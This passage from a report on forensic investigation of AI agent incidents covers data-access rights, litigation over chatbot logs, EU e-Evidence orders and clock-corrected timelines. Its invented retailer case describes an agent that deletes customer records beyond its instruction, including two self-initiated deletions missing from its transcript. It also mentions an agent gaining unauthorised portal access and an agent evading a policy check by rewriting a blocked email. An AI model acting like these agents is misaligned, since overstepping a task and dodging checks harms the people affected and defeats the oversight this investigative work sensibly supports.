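| Prosecutor | US warrant or EU production order | Provider | Set by the court in the US; 10 days in the EU, or 8 hours in an emergency | Stored content and account records |
| Regulator | Formal demand | Provider or operator | Set in the demand | Incident reports, policies and testimony, rarely made public |

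Several of these people may be able to request records of the same incident. If a clinic's agent emails a patient's records to a stranger, the employee who ran the agent, the clinic, the patient and a data protection authority can all request records of the session, and each may receive a different part of those records.

### A consumer's data-access request

People in the EU who use a consumer product such as ChatGPT or Claude can send its provider the same kind of request that car owners in the Münster study sent to manufacturers. Under Article 15 of the GDPR, as *Data Portability Revisited* (2026) explains, the company must confirm whether it processes data about the person. It must also disclose the purposes, the categories of data, the recipients and the planned retention period, and give the person a copy of the data if they ask for one. The retention period is useful even if the copy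 contains little, because an investigator can use it to estimate how long the remaining records may survive.

The provider has to make sure it is sending the data to the right person, and can ask for more information if it has reasonable doubts about the requester's identity. A request from the logged-in account should raise few doubts. If the provider has suspended the account, the user may need other proof, such as subscription receipts.

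The provider then has one month to answer. It can take two more months if the request is complex, but it must explain the delay within the first month. Anthropic keeps Claude Code sessions on consumer plans for only 30 days unless the user allows training on them, so a session could expire while the company prepares its reply. The user should send a preservation notice with the request.

Users can tell the provider that they want the data as evidence. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a dentist's patient could have a free first copy of the treatment records even though the patient wanted them for a malpractice claim. Companies can charge a reasonable fee for further copies.

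It is less clear how much of an agent's session counts as personal data, which the GDPR defines as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. The user's prompts, uploaded files and IP addresses almost certainly do. *Data Portability Revisited* describes the right of access as covering only what people enter and metadata, which would exclude anything the company has observed or inferred about them. That is probably too narrow. In 2017 the Court of Justice held that an examiner's comments on a candidate's answers were the candidate's personal data, and a classifier's score for a user's messages is a similar kind of record. A system prompt that is the same for every user and the exact version of the model are much harder to describe as personal data, so an investigator who needs them will usually have to get them another way.

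The right to a copy also must not harm the rights of others, so a provider could black out the names of people whose emails the agent had read. Toyota went further when it withheld a car's data to protect other drivers and passengers. A provider could also claim that a model's reasoning is a trade secret, since it already hides reasoning to stop competitors from copying the model. But a trade secret does not justify refusing the whole request. In a 2025 case about automated credit checks, the Court of Justice ruled that a company making such a claim must show the disputed information to the authority or court, which then decides how much the person may see.

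A good request names the account, the time window with its time zone, and any session or request identifiers from the transcript, because a vague one makes it easy for the provider to send only the standard account download. It asks for prompts, replies, tool calls and their results, reasoning, notes that the provider added to the user's messages, safety flags, model names and sign-in records. It also asks the provider to list anything it has withheld and say why. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) lists both access and erasure among the rights of chatbot users, but a user who wants evidence should not ask for erasure in the same letter.

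The provider will often reply in JSON, which *Data Portability Revisited* describes as having little practical use for ordinary consumers. An investigator may prefer JSON because a program can sort the entries by time and compare them with the transcript on the user's disk.

### What requests to AI companies have produced

Research on data-access requests has focused on other kinds of company. *Qualitative In-Depth Analysis of GDPR Data Subject Access Requests and Responses* (2025) tested Amazon, Google, Facebook, Microsoft, LinkedIn, Apple and WhatsApp with real accounts and compared each company's reply with its privacy policy. A user could make the same comparison with an AI provider. If the policy lists usage logs and the reply contains none, the user can ask specifically for them.

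Two complaints against OpenAI concerned its answers to people who asked about their personal data. In 2023 the privacy researcher Lukasz Olejnik complained to Poland's data protection authority that OpenAI had not properly explained how it had used his data in training. In 2024 the Austrian group noyb complained on behalf of a public figure whose date of birth ChatGPT kept getting wrong. According to noyb, OpenAI did not disclose what data it held about the person, where the data came from or who had received it.

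Both complaints concerned what a model had learned about someone. *Machine Learners Should Acknowledge the Legal Implications of Large Language Models* (2025) explains that a company can hardly retrieve one person's data from a trained model, and suggests probing the model with test prompts and presenting the results as approximations. A session log is an ordinary stored record, so a provider has no such excuse for failing to find it. Requesting a test account's data can show how much of the log the provider hands over.

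### Employees and their employers

The GDPR distinguishes between a controller, which decides why and how to use personal data, and a processor, which handles the data on the controller's behalf. When a company gives its staff a coding agent or builds one on a provider's API, the company is normally the controller and the provider its processor. The controller must answer data-access requests, so an employee who writes to the provider will usually have to ask the employer instead. The provider must help the employer answer.

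This is awkward if the employer blames the employee. Suppose an agent deletes a customer database and the company claims its engineer ordered it. The engineer would need the company's cooperation to get the session transcript that might show otherwise. The company must still answer the engineer's request, but it can only supply what it has kept or knows how to export. The engineer should specifically ask for an export from the provider, and do so before the retention period ends.

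An employee should also write to the provider in two situations. The first is when the provider keeps records for its own purposes, such as billing, because it may be the controller of those records and so should answer requests for them itself. The second is when the employee used a personal account for work, because the provider then deals with the employee as a consumer. Using a personal login took the session outside the company's zero data retention contract, but it could also let the employee get the record directly from the provider.

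### What a business can demand

The GDPR's right of access belongs to individuals, so a business has to rely mainly on its contract with the provider. If the provider processes personal data for a customer in the EU, the contract must require it to help with data-access requests, provide the information needed to show that it follows the rules, and allow audits. The provider must also report personal data breaches to the customer without undue delay.

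The provider does not promise a transcript in any of these terms. An audit can show whether the provider deletes data on time, but it is not designed to establish what an agent did at a particular time. An API customer without an export can only send the request identifiers to the provider's support or security staff and ask what they can find. A company that depends on agents should therefore negotiate terms before an incident. The most useful terms would require the provider to preserve a named session on request and hand over specified fields by a set deadline.

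The company that holds the logs can also change. EPIC's *Character.AI Chat Logs for 20M Users Enter Chapter 11 Sale* reports that users' conversations with a company's chatbots became part of a bankruptcy sale. In that case, the customer should write to the bankrupt provider and any buyer.

### People without an account

An agent can harm someone who has never used it, for example by publishing their address or cancelling their booking. If the GDPR applies, this person can request their own data, but the request normally has to go to the operator. The provider may be unable to find the session from the victim's name alone, so the victim should supply details that would appear in the log, such as the email address the agent wrote to, the exact time or a booking number.

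Even a complete answer would cover only data about the victim, so it might include the leaked address but not the instruction that led the agent to leak it. If the operator is an individual who used the agent for purely personal purposes, the GDPR may not bind them. The victim could then send the request only to the provider of the consumer product, which would have to weigh it against its user's privacy.

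The United States has no national equivalent of the GDPR. California residents can request their personal information from larger companies, which have 45 days to answer and can take another 45. Victims in other states may only be able to write to the provider and ask. A victim who does not know who ran the agent can sue an unnamed defendant and ask the court to allow an early subpoena to the provider or website to identify the account holder.

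### Civil discovery in the United States

Each side in a US civil case can demand relevant documents from the other, a process called discovery. Each must produce records it can obtain as well as those in its own files. A victim suing an operator can therefore ask the operator for transcripts that the provider holds but the operator can export. The victim should make this request first, because it avoids a dispute with the provider, which is not a party to the case.

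The litigant can also subpoena the provider. The provider may reply that the Stored Communications Act, which governs when communication services can disclose messages, forbids it to give content to a private litigant. Courts have read the Act this way for email and social media companies, but as with preservation requests, it is debatable whether a model provider is a communication service under the Act. The account holder's consent generally removes the obstacle, and a court can press an operator that is a party to the case to consent.

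A litigant who sues the provider can demand its logs directly, but getting them can take a long time, as it did in The New York Times' lawsuit against OpenAI.

### The New York Times and OpenAI's logs

The Times sued in December 2023, alleging that OpenAI had copied its articles to train models and that ChatGPT sometimes repeated them. Other news publishers brought similar suits and wanted to search ChatGPT's output for their own text. Although the dispute is about copyright rather than agents, it produced the most detailed public account of what happens when a court makes a provider preserve and hand over its logs.

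In January 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang refused to order OpenAI to keep everything. She asked whether it could instead separate or anonymise the chats that users had asked it to delete. By May, OpenAI had not said whether it would preserve them without an order. In *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*, Wang (2025) then ordered it to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted", even if a user had asked for the deletion or a privacy law might require it.

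According to OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025), the order covered the Free, Plus, Pro and Team versions of ChatGPT and most use of the API, but not ChatGPT Enterprise, ChatGPT Edu or API customers with zero data retention. OpenAI appealed, objecting that the order was far too broad and conflicted with the company's promises to users. Meanwhile, it stored the data separately, where only a small legal and security team could access it.

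The two sides later agreed to end the order. Under the US District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI’s Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025), OpenAI could resume normal deletion from 26 September 2025. It still had to keep the data it had already set aside, except data from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK, and to continue preserving the output of accounts linked to certain websites the publishers had named.

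A chat that an American user deleted in the summer of 2025 may therefore still exist in OpenAI's segregated store, well past its normal expiry date. OpenAI says it will use that store only to meet legal obligations, so an investigator in another case would probably need a court order to get the chat.

The dispute over which logs OpenAI had to hand over lasted longer. According to OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit*, the Times first demanded 1.4 billion conversations. The publishers, filing jointly as News Plaintiffs (2026), say they asked for 120 million and then accepted OpenAI's proposal of 20 million as a first step. OpenAI then offered to search the 20 million itself and hand over only the conversations that involved the publishers' work. Wang rejected this and ordered OpenAI to produce the whole sample, with users' identities removed.

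OpenAI's main objection was that nearly all of these users had nothing to do with the lawsuit. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI’s Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert* quotes the company's argument that no court would make Google hand over "millions of irrelevant Gmail messages". The publishers answered that a protective order already barred their lawyers and experts from disclosing the material, and that nobody had breached it in two years. They also pointed to Anthropic, which had agreed to produce 5 million pairs of prompts and outputs in another copyright case. OpenAI (2025) replied in a letter to the court that Anthropic had volunteered, so the judge in that case never had to rule on the question.

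According to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026), Wang considered the privacy risk acceptable because she had cut the volume from tens of billions of logs to 20 million, OpenAI would remove identifying details, and the protective order limited what the publishers could do with the rest. Conversations without any of the publishers' text could also be relevant to OpenAI's defence that its copying was fair use. National Law Review (2026) reports that on 5 January 2026 District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order for the entire sample. ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* quotes his finding that Wang's rulings were "neither clearly erroneous nor contrary to law".

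By then OpenAI had delivered a version, but it had used an AI tool to make more than 19 billion redactions, roughly a thousand per conversation, and Wang called the result "unusable". OpenAI supplied a less redacted version on 22 January 2026, about 20 months after the publishers first asked for output logs.

Someone investigating an agent needs a much smaller set of data, perhaps one account's sessions on one day, which avoids most of the objections about volume and uninvolved users. But redaction could damage an agent's transcript even more than a chat transcript, because file paths, email addresses and account names are often the evidence. An investigator should ask the provider to replace each sensitive value with a consistent label, so that it is still clear when two calls acted on the same file.

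In March 2026, Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reported that Wang had ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs from before the company introduced a filter to stop ChatGPT from repeating protected text. *OpenAI must produce millions more ChatGPT conversations in US copyright cases* (Whitford and Rubenfeld, 2026) described these anonymous conversations as recently discovered.

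The publishers asked the court to penalise OpenAI in July 2026. According to their motion, OpenAI kept logs in searchable tables for 30 days and then deleted or compressed them, which made tens of billions of conversations unsearchable. They also allege that OpenAI destroyed nearly all of its API logs and kept deleting data after the preservation order. By their count, OpenAI had to replace more than a million of the 20 million chosen conversations because it had deleted the originals, and another 731,402 because of a processing error. Their most serious allegation is that OpenAI told the court it could not search its logs for their articles when it had already done so.

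These are one side's claims, and many of the supporting passages are blacked out in the public version. *OpenAI says news outlets' sanctions motion seeks to 'rewrite history'* (MLex, 2026) reports that OpenAI accused the publishers of seeking an "end run around proving their case". *OpenAI Defends Actions Against News Plaintiffs' Discovery Sanctions Motion* (Mealey's, 2026) adds that OpenAI called its conduct routine for a heavily contested lawsuit. *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the publishers were still waiting for a ruling on the main issues in early November.

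If the publishers are right about the 30-day tables, a log can become much harder to retrieve well before the provider deletes it. In that case, investigators should request the logs in the first month, even if the published retention period is longer. They should also ask how the provider stores its logs and what it can search them by, instead of accepting a general statement that a search is impossible.

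### The chats of dead users

When a user dies, relatives may be unable to open the account. In August 2025 Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. Her estate is suing OpenAI and Microsoft, claiming that ChatGPT intensified his delusions about her (Fortune, 2025). The estate also alleges that OpenAI is refusing to provide the full chat logs, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Microsoft, Sam Altman sued for wrongful death in murder-suicide case* (2025). The estate has some of the conversations, since its complaint, as quoted in TechBriefly's *Estate sues OpenAI claiming ChatGPT drove man to murder his mother* (2025), includes passages in which ChatGPT told Soelberg that he was being watched. But the estate can't tell from a selection what he asked before those replies, or how often the chatbot contradicted him.

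Soelberg's estate brought a separate federal lawsuit. The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports that in April 2026 a judge ruled that the family's existing suit in a California court was not enough reason to dismiss the federal one. The ruling did not settle who may see the chats, but the estate can use discovery to demand them while the case continues.

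Relatives of a user who has died have few simple options. The GDPR does not cover dead people's data, although EU countries can make their own rules. Most US states let an executor obtain the content of a dead person's electronic communications only if that person had consented. Those laws were written with email in mind, so it is uncertain how they apply to conversations with a company's own model. Relatives who have lawful access to a device that is still logged in should export the account's data before anyone closes the account.

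### Prosecutors and police

In the United States, police generally need a warrant to obtain the content of stored communications. To issue one, a judge must find probable cause that the records contain evidence of a crime. A subpoena is enough for basic account details, such as the customer's name and payment method. Investigators who know only which account an agent used might therefore begin with a subpoena and use those details to support a warrant application.

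Police and prosecutors already use chatbot records. Slashdot's *Chatbot Conversations Can Become Evidence in Court* (2026) relays a Washington Post report that a growing number of Americans have had their conversations made public in court. According to Particle News' *OpenAI faces new scrutiny over missed police alerts*, prosecutors in Tampa quoted a murder suspect's chats in charging documents, and OpenAI said it had shared data with police after a shooting at Florida State University. Readers can't tell from a quotation in a charging document whether police got the chat from the provider or from the suspect's phone. The source matters for an agent's records because the two copies may contain different parts of the session.

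Users may have little success in objecting to disclosure. MediaPost's *OpenAI Pushes Judge To Throw Out Privacy Suit* (2026) reports that, in a separate privacy lawsuit, OpenAI argued that its terms expressly warn users that it may disclose their prompts to third parties. This argument is in tension with its defence of users' privacy against the Times, although a warning that disclosure is possible does not justify every demand.

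The US Justice Department also wants prosecutors to consider the quality of a company's records when they assess its compliance programme. Robinson reports that, under the department's December 2026 memorandum, prosecutors are to consider whether those records permit "a reliable account" of people's instructions and of what the AI system did. An operator with poor logs could therefore be in a weaker position even if its agent's conduct was an accident.

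### The EU's e-Evidence Regulation

Prosecutors in the EU have had a new way to obtain data since 18 August 2026, when the e-Evidence Regulation began to apply. A judicial authority in one member state can order a service provider in another to produce or preserve data without using that country's usual legal assistance procedures. Orrick's *New EU Rules on Cross-Border Access to Electronic Evidence* (2026) explains that the orders apply wherever the provider stores the data. HaystackID's *The Eight-Hour Clock Starts Today* gives the deadlines as 10 days, or eight hours in an emergency, with penalties of up to 2% of worldwide annual turnover for ignoring an order. The orders operate in every member state except Denmark.

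A preservation order lasts up to 60 days, and according to Prighter's *EU e-Evidence*, the authority can extend it by 30. A provider that normally deletes its logs after 30 days would then have to keep them while a prosecutor prepares the order to produce them. But according to Bird & Bird's *EU e-Evidence Package*, the Regulation covers only data already stored when an order arrives, so an authority cannot use it to make a provider start logging a suspect's agent.

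It is uncertain whether AI providers fall under the Regulation. Mondaq's *Ireland at the Centre of e-Evidence Package* describes the relevant group as online services whose core activity is messaging or storing users' data. Digital Policy Alert's *Transposition period concludes for Directive (EU) 2023/1544*, which covers the companion law on providers' legal representatives, lists two exclusions: services that store data only as a side activity, and services whose users communicate only with the provider.

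A chatbot seems to fit the second exclusion, since its user writes only to the provider's model. An API that keeps logs for 30 days to detect abuse seems to fit the first. The case for coverage is stronger for hosted agents such as Claude Managed Agents, which store conversations and files until the customer deletes them, and for a chat app in which several users can write to each other. Until a court decides, a prosecutor may have to argue for coverage product by product.

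The Regulation clearly covers the other services where an agent leaves traces, such as email and cloud hosting, so a prosecutor can order an email company to produce the messages an agent sent. Such an order should normally go to the data controller, but it can go directly to a processor if approaching the controller might damage the investigation. This exception could help when the suspect is an operator that stores its agent's logs with a cloud company.

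A judge must issue or approve an order for the content of messages, and the offence must usually carry a maximum sentence of at least three years. An agent's mistake that led only to a civil claim would not qualify. National arrangements may also cause delays. Conventus Law's *EU e-Evidence Day One Is Approaching* warned shortly before the start date that many countries had not yet adopted the rules or named the authorities that the system depends on. Ireland, where OpenAI and Anthropic both have subsidiaries, has done so. According to McCann FitzGerald's *E-Evidence Regulation*, a 2026 Irish law created a Director of Criminal Justice International Cooperation as the country's central authority.

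### Regulators

A regulator can ask for material that customers rarely see, such as a provider's internal reports on an incident. In October 2026 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, sent subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). Curi (2026) first reported the demands in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*.

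Most of the details in Bot Mutiny's *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (2026) come from one unnamed person familiar with the investigation. Each demand runs to more than 50 pages. The FTC wants documents about security incidents and safeguards, marketing materials and privacy policies, and plans to send demands to other AI organisations later. OpenAI promised to "engage constructively with the FTC", according to Stanciuc's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents* (2026). On 26 October the FTC also demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives, according to Curi's *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026).

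The mix of documents suggests that the FTC is comparing what the companies promised with what happened. That comparison could reveal when a provider learned of an incident and what it did next, but it does not require reconstructing any one session step by step. The law also restricts what the FTC can publish from the companies' answers to such demands, so a victim may not get to see them.

In the EU, a complaint to a data protection authority may be more useful to an individual. The authority can order a company to hand over any personal data it needs for an investigation, including data the company withheld from the complainant. It can then order the company to answer the original request properly.

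On 3 December 2026, Robinson reports, New York's Department of Financial Services also requested information about agents from the companies it regulates and other interested parties. It asked whether they can tell an agent's action from a customer's, and how they document an agent's reasoning and the customer's permission for it to act. The request is about general practice and does not demand the logs of a particular agent. Answers are due by 16 February 2027.

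## Joining the sources into one timeline

Once the provider has replied, an investigator may have several records of the same run. Different programs wrote them, using different clocks, and each may have gaps. To join them, the investigator converts every entry to the same format, matches entries that describe the same action, corrects the timestamps for differences between the clocks, marks what is missing from each source, and works out what prompted each action.

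In this invented example, a small retailer tells its agent to "merge the duplicate customer records". The agent runs on an office computer and sends commands to a database at a hosting company. The agent deletes many duplicates, but also the records of several real customers. The investigator obtains three records of the incident. The example covers only the deletions.

- The provider's log shows 49 tool requests, each to delete one customer record. It also contains the text the model received and its replies.
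- The local transcript on the office computer shows 46 requests. An approval rule blocked one of them because the customer had an unpaid invoice.
- The database log shows 48 deletion commands. All came through one login, which the agent shares with two employees, and from one network address, because everybody reaches the database through the same server.

The hosting company also has a backup from that morning, which still contains the deleted records.

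### Putting the entries into one format

*SoK*, a survey of timeline methods (Breitinger, Studiawan and Hargreaves, 2025), defines a timeline entry as a time in a standard format, a source, and a context that explains what the time refers to. The source should be as exact as possible, so "line 212 of the session file" is better than "the transcript". For an agent, it helps to add the call identifier, the login, the record the command acted on, and the outcome. Investigators should keep the original time and time zone beside the converted time so that others can find conversion errors.

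The context matters because the three sources record the times of different events. In this case, the transcript records when the harness saved the model's request, the database log records when the database ran the command, and the provider's log records when a request reached the provider's servers. *SoK* (Heinzl and Nissl, 2026), a separate survey of how security software reasons about time, distinguishes when something happened from when a system observed it. An investigator who sorts both kinds of time together may get the order of events wrong even if every clock is right.

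Breitinger and colleagues also warn against treating an entry as an event. A line in the database log is an entry, and the deletion is an event that the investigator infers from it. One event may produce several entries, and the number can vary between sources. Cai and colleagues point out that an agent's log records what the agent did, while a log of function calls records what the program's code did. One request to merge two customers might appear in a database as a query, an update and a deletion. The retailer's totals are comparable only because each request deletes exactly one record.

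### Matching the entries

The provider's log and the transcript both contain call identifiers, and 46 of them match. The database never received these identifiers, so the investigator needs another way to connect its log to the others. The customer number works well here because nobody can delete the same record twice unless someone restores it. Repeatable actions, such as emailing the same customer, are harder to match and may also require comparing times.

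Investigators should match records by identifier first and use times only for records that remain unmatched. The matches are later used to measure the local clock's error, so it would be circular to make them by assuming the clock was right.

| Requests | Provider's log | Local transcript | Database log |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 deletions in every source | 45 | 45 | 45 |
| 1 request that the approval rule blocked | 1 | 1 | 0 |
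| 3 deletions without a local entry | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Total | 49 | 46 | 48 |

Comparing only the totals undercounts the missing entries. The transcript has 46 requests and the database has 48 deletions, which suggests that the transcript is missing two entries. It is missing three, because the 46 requests include the blocked one, which deleted nothing.

The investigator should also check that the customer in the blocked request is not among the 48 whose records the database deleted. *Auditable Agents* describes an agent that rewrites an email after a policy check blocks it, then sends the new version with a person's approval. If the log omits the first attempt, an auditor can't tell whether the final email was an ordinary action or a way around the policy. In the retailer's case, the customer with the unpaid invoice is still in the database, so the agent did not find another way to delete that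 record.

### Correcting the local clock

Computer clocks are often wrong by several seconds. Heinzl and Nissl cite a 2007 study of about 8,000 web servers in which only about 74% were within 10 seconds of a reference clock. Synchronisation may have improved since then, but an investigator still has to measure the error.

Vanini, Hargreaves and colleagues (2024), in *Was the clock correct?*, explain how to do this with "time anchors", which are traces that have both a time from the local clock and a time from a reliable outside clock. The error, or skew, is

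S = T_E − T_S

where T_E is the outside time and T_S is the local system's time. Each of the 45 matched deletions is a time anchor, because the transcript supplies T_S and the database log supplies T_E. This treats the database's clock as correct, which is reasonable if the hosting company keeps it synchronised. If it is wrong too, the corrected order of events still holds, but the times of day do not.

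The median of the 45 differences is 7.4 seconds, and every difference is within 0.3 seconds of it, so the local clock was about 7.4 seconds slow. The median is safer than the average because a few commands delayed by a busy database would distort the average.

The differences also include the time a command took to reach the database. The transcript limits how long this delay could have been, because it records when each result came back. For one deletion, the harness saved the request at 14:26:03.1 and the result at 14:26:03.3, while the database recorded running the command at 14:26:10.5. The command must have run between the request and the result, so the local clock was 7.2 to 7.4 seconds behind the database's. The delay could therefore have inflated the estimate by at most 0.2 seconds.

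The correction reverses the order of one message and one deletion. During the run, an employee noticed a mistake and typed, "Don't delete people just because they share an address." The transcript puts this message at 14:32:10.0. The database deleted a customer who shared an address with his father at 14:32:14.2, and this is one of the three deletions without a local entry. By the uncorrected times, the agent appears to have disobeyed the employee. Adding 7.4 seconds moves the message to 14:32:17.4, which is 3.2 seconds after the deletion.

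Under Heinzl and Nissl's rule, such an order is certain when the two times differ by more than the sum of their clocks' possible errors. With the database's clock as the reference, the only error is in the corrected local time. That error is at most 0.5 seconds, from a spread of 0.3 seconds and a delay of up to 0.2 seconds, so a gap of 3.2 seconds is more than enough to establish the order. If the gap had been 0.4 seconds, the investigator would have to report that the order was unknown.

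The provider's log could not have settled this, because a harness may hold a message typed while the agent is working and send it with the next request. The provider can therefore receive a message well after the employee typed it.

The calculation assumes that the local clock was equally slow throughout. Vanini and colleagues warn that a clock can be right at two nearby anchors and wrong in between, for example if somebody changes the time and then changes it back. In the retailer's case, 33 of the anchors come before the employee's message and 12 after it, with the same error on both sides. The investigator should still look for what Vanini and colleagues call time anomalies, such as an entry in the operating system's log showing that somebody changed the clock, or a photo named IMG_003 with an earlier creation time than IMG_002.

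Some evidence of order doesn't depend on clocks, such as line numbers in log files and sequence numbers in databases. *Beyond timestamps* (Dreier, Vanini and colleagues, 2024) uses both, and builds a separate timeline for each source before integrating them. Such evidence helps when timestamps are missing, as they were in an investigation by METR, a group that evaluates AI models. It also helps with the retailer's three unrecorded deletions. The database ran them one after another, between the 33rd and 34th deletions that the transcript records, so the investigator knows where in the transcript to look for a gap.

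### What the missing entries could mean

The provider's log shows that the model requested the three deletions, and the database log shows that they happened. Neither log shows why the transcript omits them. Several explanations are possible, and each would leave different traces.

| Explanation | What would support it |
|---|---|
| The investigator's software skipped some lines | The entries are in the original file |
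| The harness failed to save them | The runtime log shows an error or a restart at that moment |
| A subagent or another session made the requests | The provider's log gives a different session identifier, and the entries are in another transcript |
| Somebody used the same API key on another computer | The provider's log gives a different network address |
| Somebody removed the entries | An earlier copy of the transcript contains them |

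It makes sense to check the original file first, because that takes only minutes and may reveal a mistake by the investigator, and then the provider's log of the model's following request. Each request repeats the conversation so far, so this one should contain the three tool calls and their results if they belonged to the same session. If it doesn't, and the harness had not summarised the conversation in the meantime, a subagent or another session probably made the requests.

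If the next request does contain the three calls, the harness had them in memory and either failed to write them to disk or wrote them and somebody later removed them. It is difficult to tell which happened, because a runtime log like OpenClaw's may still list the calls in either case. Similarly, if the entry after the gap refers to a parent entry that is not in the file, something has been lost, but the broken link doesn't show how. The best evidence of removal is an earlier copy of the transcript that still contains the three entries, perhaps in a routine backup of the office computer.

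Even with all three sources, it may be impossible to tell whether the three deletions went through the retailer's approval check. The approval rule ran in the harness, and only the transcript recorded its decisions. *Auditable Agents* distinguishes between records that show compliance with a policy, records that show a violation, and records that leave the matter undecidable because a necessary field is missing. The record of these deletions is of the third kind. The morning's backup can show whether any of these customers had an unpaid invoice, and so whether the rule should have blocked the request, but not whether the rule ran.

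### What prompted each deletion

The investigator can now apply Gruber and Hilgert's four labels to the 48 deletions, using the backup to see what each deleted record contained and the provider's log to see what the agent had read before it acted.

Thirty-seven records were exact duplicates, and the agent had copied any extra details to the record it kept. The employee asked for this, so these deletions count as instructed.

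Nine of the deleted records belonged to people who shared a surname and address with another customer. The employee's instruction didn't define "duplicate", so the agent had to choose a meaning, and it chose a bad one. The agent deleted all nine before the employee sent the message about shared addresses. One deletion had seemed to come after that message until the investigator corrected the clock.

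The other two records had no counterpart. In the reply where it requested their deletion, the model wrote that the customers had been inactive since 2019. The input in the provider's log contains no instruction to remove inactive customers, so these deletions are self-initiated. Both deletions are among the three without a local entry.

An investigator should be more careful with "self-initiated" than with the other labels, because it applies only if no instruction prompted the action, and an old instruction may remain in the agent's memory. The provider's log is strong evidence here because it contains the text the model received. If the log contained only the tool requests, "undetermined" would be the safer label.

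### The same case without the provider's log

Now suppose that nobody investigates for six weeks and the provider has deleted its log. Delays can be even longer. Goli (2026), in *Five Questions Security Teams Must Be Able to Answer*, reports that an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to files on an Australian government portal on 18 June, and that the agency was not notified until 10 September. A log kept for only 30 days would have been deleted long before then.

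Much of the retailer's reconstruction is still possible. The customer numbers of 45 deletions still appear in both the transcript and the database log, so the investigator can match the deletions and correct the local clock as before. The blocked request is also still in the transcript.

The other three deletions now appear only in the database log, under a login that the agent shares with two employees. The agent may have made them without recording them, or an employee may have made them by hand while the agent was working. The investigator can no longer conclude from these deletions that the transcript is incomplete, because it should not contain deletions made by an employee.

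The timing does not establish whether the agent or an employee made the three deletions. They came about two seconds apart in the middle of the agent's run, which might suggest a program, but an employee who selected three customers on the screen and deleted them together could leave a similar pattern.

Forensic scientists usually compare two such explanations with a likelihood ratio:

LR = P(E | H₁) / P(E | H₂)

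The evidence E is three deletions that appear in the database log but not in the transcript. H₁ is the hypothesis that the agent made them, and H₂ is the hypothesis that an employee did. A ratio well above 1 supports H₁, and a ratio well below 1 supports H₂.

H₁ requires that a harness that saved 46 other requests lost three in a row, or that somebody removed them, while H₂ requires that an employee deleted three real customers by hand during a few seconds of the agent's run. Both seem unlikely, and the investigator has no data on how often either happens. The Forensic Science Regulator's *Forensic science activities* (2026), guidance for experts in England and Wales, advises them to reconsider whether comparing two explanations can usefully address the issue if the evidence is very improbable under both. An honest investigator would therefore report the source of these deletions as undetermined.

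| What prompted the deletion | All three sources | Provider's log expired |
|---|---|---|
| Instructed | 37 | 37 |
| Derived from a vague instruction | 9 | 8 |
| Self-initiated | 2 | 0 |
| Undetermined | 0 | 3 |

The loss is worse than three deletions out of 48 suggests, because it includes the two self-initiated deletions, which were the clearest evidence that the agent had gone beyond its task. The retailer could have avoided this by giving the agent its own login, in line with Goli's advice that every agent should have a unique identity. The database log alone would then have shown that the three commands came through the agent's login.

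If the agent had no separate login, the investigator can still interview the two employees, check whether they were at work, and look for logs in the software they use to edit customer records. If that software logged every deletion its users made but has no entry for these three deletions, the agent is the more likely source.

### Reporting how certain each finding is

Examiners can be confidently wrong about digital evidence. *Adding transparency to uncertainty* (Sunde and Franqueira, 2023) describes an earlier experiment in which practitioners analysed the same evidence file. Some concluded that the suspect had committed a crime and others that he had not. Their reports were convincing in tone, but each considered only one explanation.

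Under the Forensic Science Regulator's guidance, experts should separate what they observed from what they concluded. An examiner who found no local entry for these three deletions can report that as a fact, but "the harness did not record them" is an opinion, because somebody may have removed the entries. A list of possible reasons for the missing entries is an investigative opinion, which doesn't measure how strongly the evidence supports each reason. Measuring that requires the expert to compare at least two explanations that cannot both be true.

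The guidance also distinguishes the levels at which an expert can answer a question. In the retailer's case, the database log can answer a question about the source of a command by showing which login it came through. Who or what deleted the customer is a question about activity, which requires more evidence. The court decides whether anybody committed an offence. Mayer's rule for cars, that a device, an account and a driver are separate findings, guards against the same mistake of treating evidence for one as evidence for another.

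Experts should also say how much others might disagree. The Regulator expects a broad range of opinion where relevant published data are scarce and the assumptions are controversial. Few people have studied how often a harness fails to save an entry, so opinions about the gap in the transcript could vary widely. Experts still have these duties when no figures exist, because ISO's *Forensic sciences* (2025), an international standard on interpretation, applies to every forensic discipline and covers opinions based on human judgement as well as statistics.

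Sunde and Franqueira suggest rating the credibility of a source and of the information in it separately, then using the lower rating. They assess relevance separately from credibility, based on how much the evidence makes an explanation more or less likely. When the provider's log has expired, the database log is still highly credible evidence that three deletions took place, but it is almost irrelevant to whether the agent or an employee made them, because it would look the same either way.

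*HANSARD* (Sardianos, Pla and colleagues, 2026), a proposed design for recording what groups of agents do, sets much stricter limits. Under this design, an ordinary log supports only hypotheses. To describe what was recorded, an investigator needs a sealed log that can reveal omissions. To claim that an action caused the harm, they also need to rerun the events without that action. To name a responsible party, they need independent records from separate organisations.

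Under these rules, even the 45 deletions that appear in all three of the retailer's sources would count only as a hypothesis. That seems too strict for an ordinary accident, and the scheme is meant for agents that may be trying to defeat an investigation. But the demand for independent records is worth keeping. When the provider's log expires, the retailer controls the transcript, and its own staff can use the login recorded in the database log. If the retailer is in a dispute with the provider, a court may reasonably want more evidence than that.

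Three labels are enough for a case of this size. A finding is *confirmed* if records held by different organisations agree and no reasonable alternative remains. It is *supported* if the evidence favours it but another explanation is possible. It is *open* if the evidence favours no single explanation.

| Finding | All three sources | Provider's log expired |
|---|---|---|
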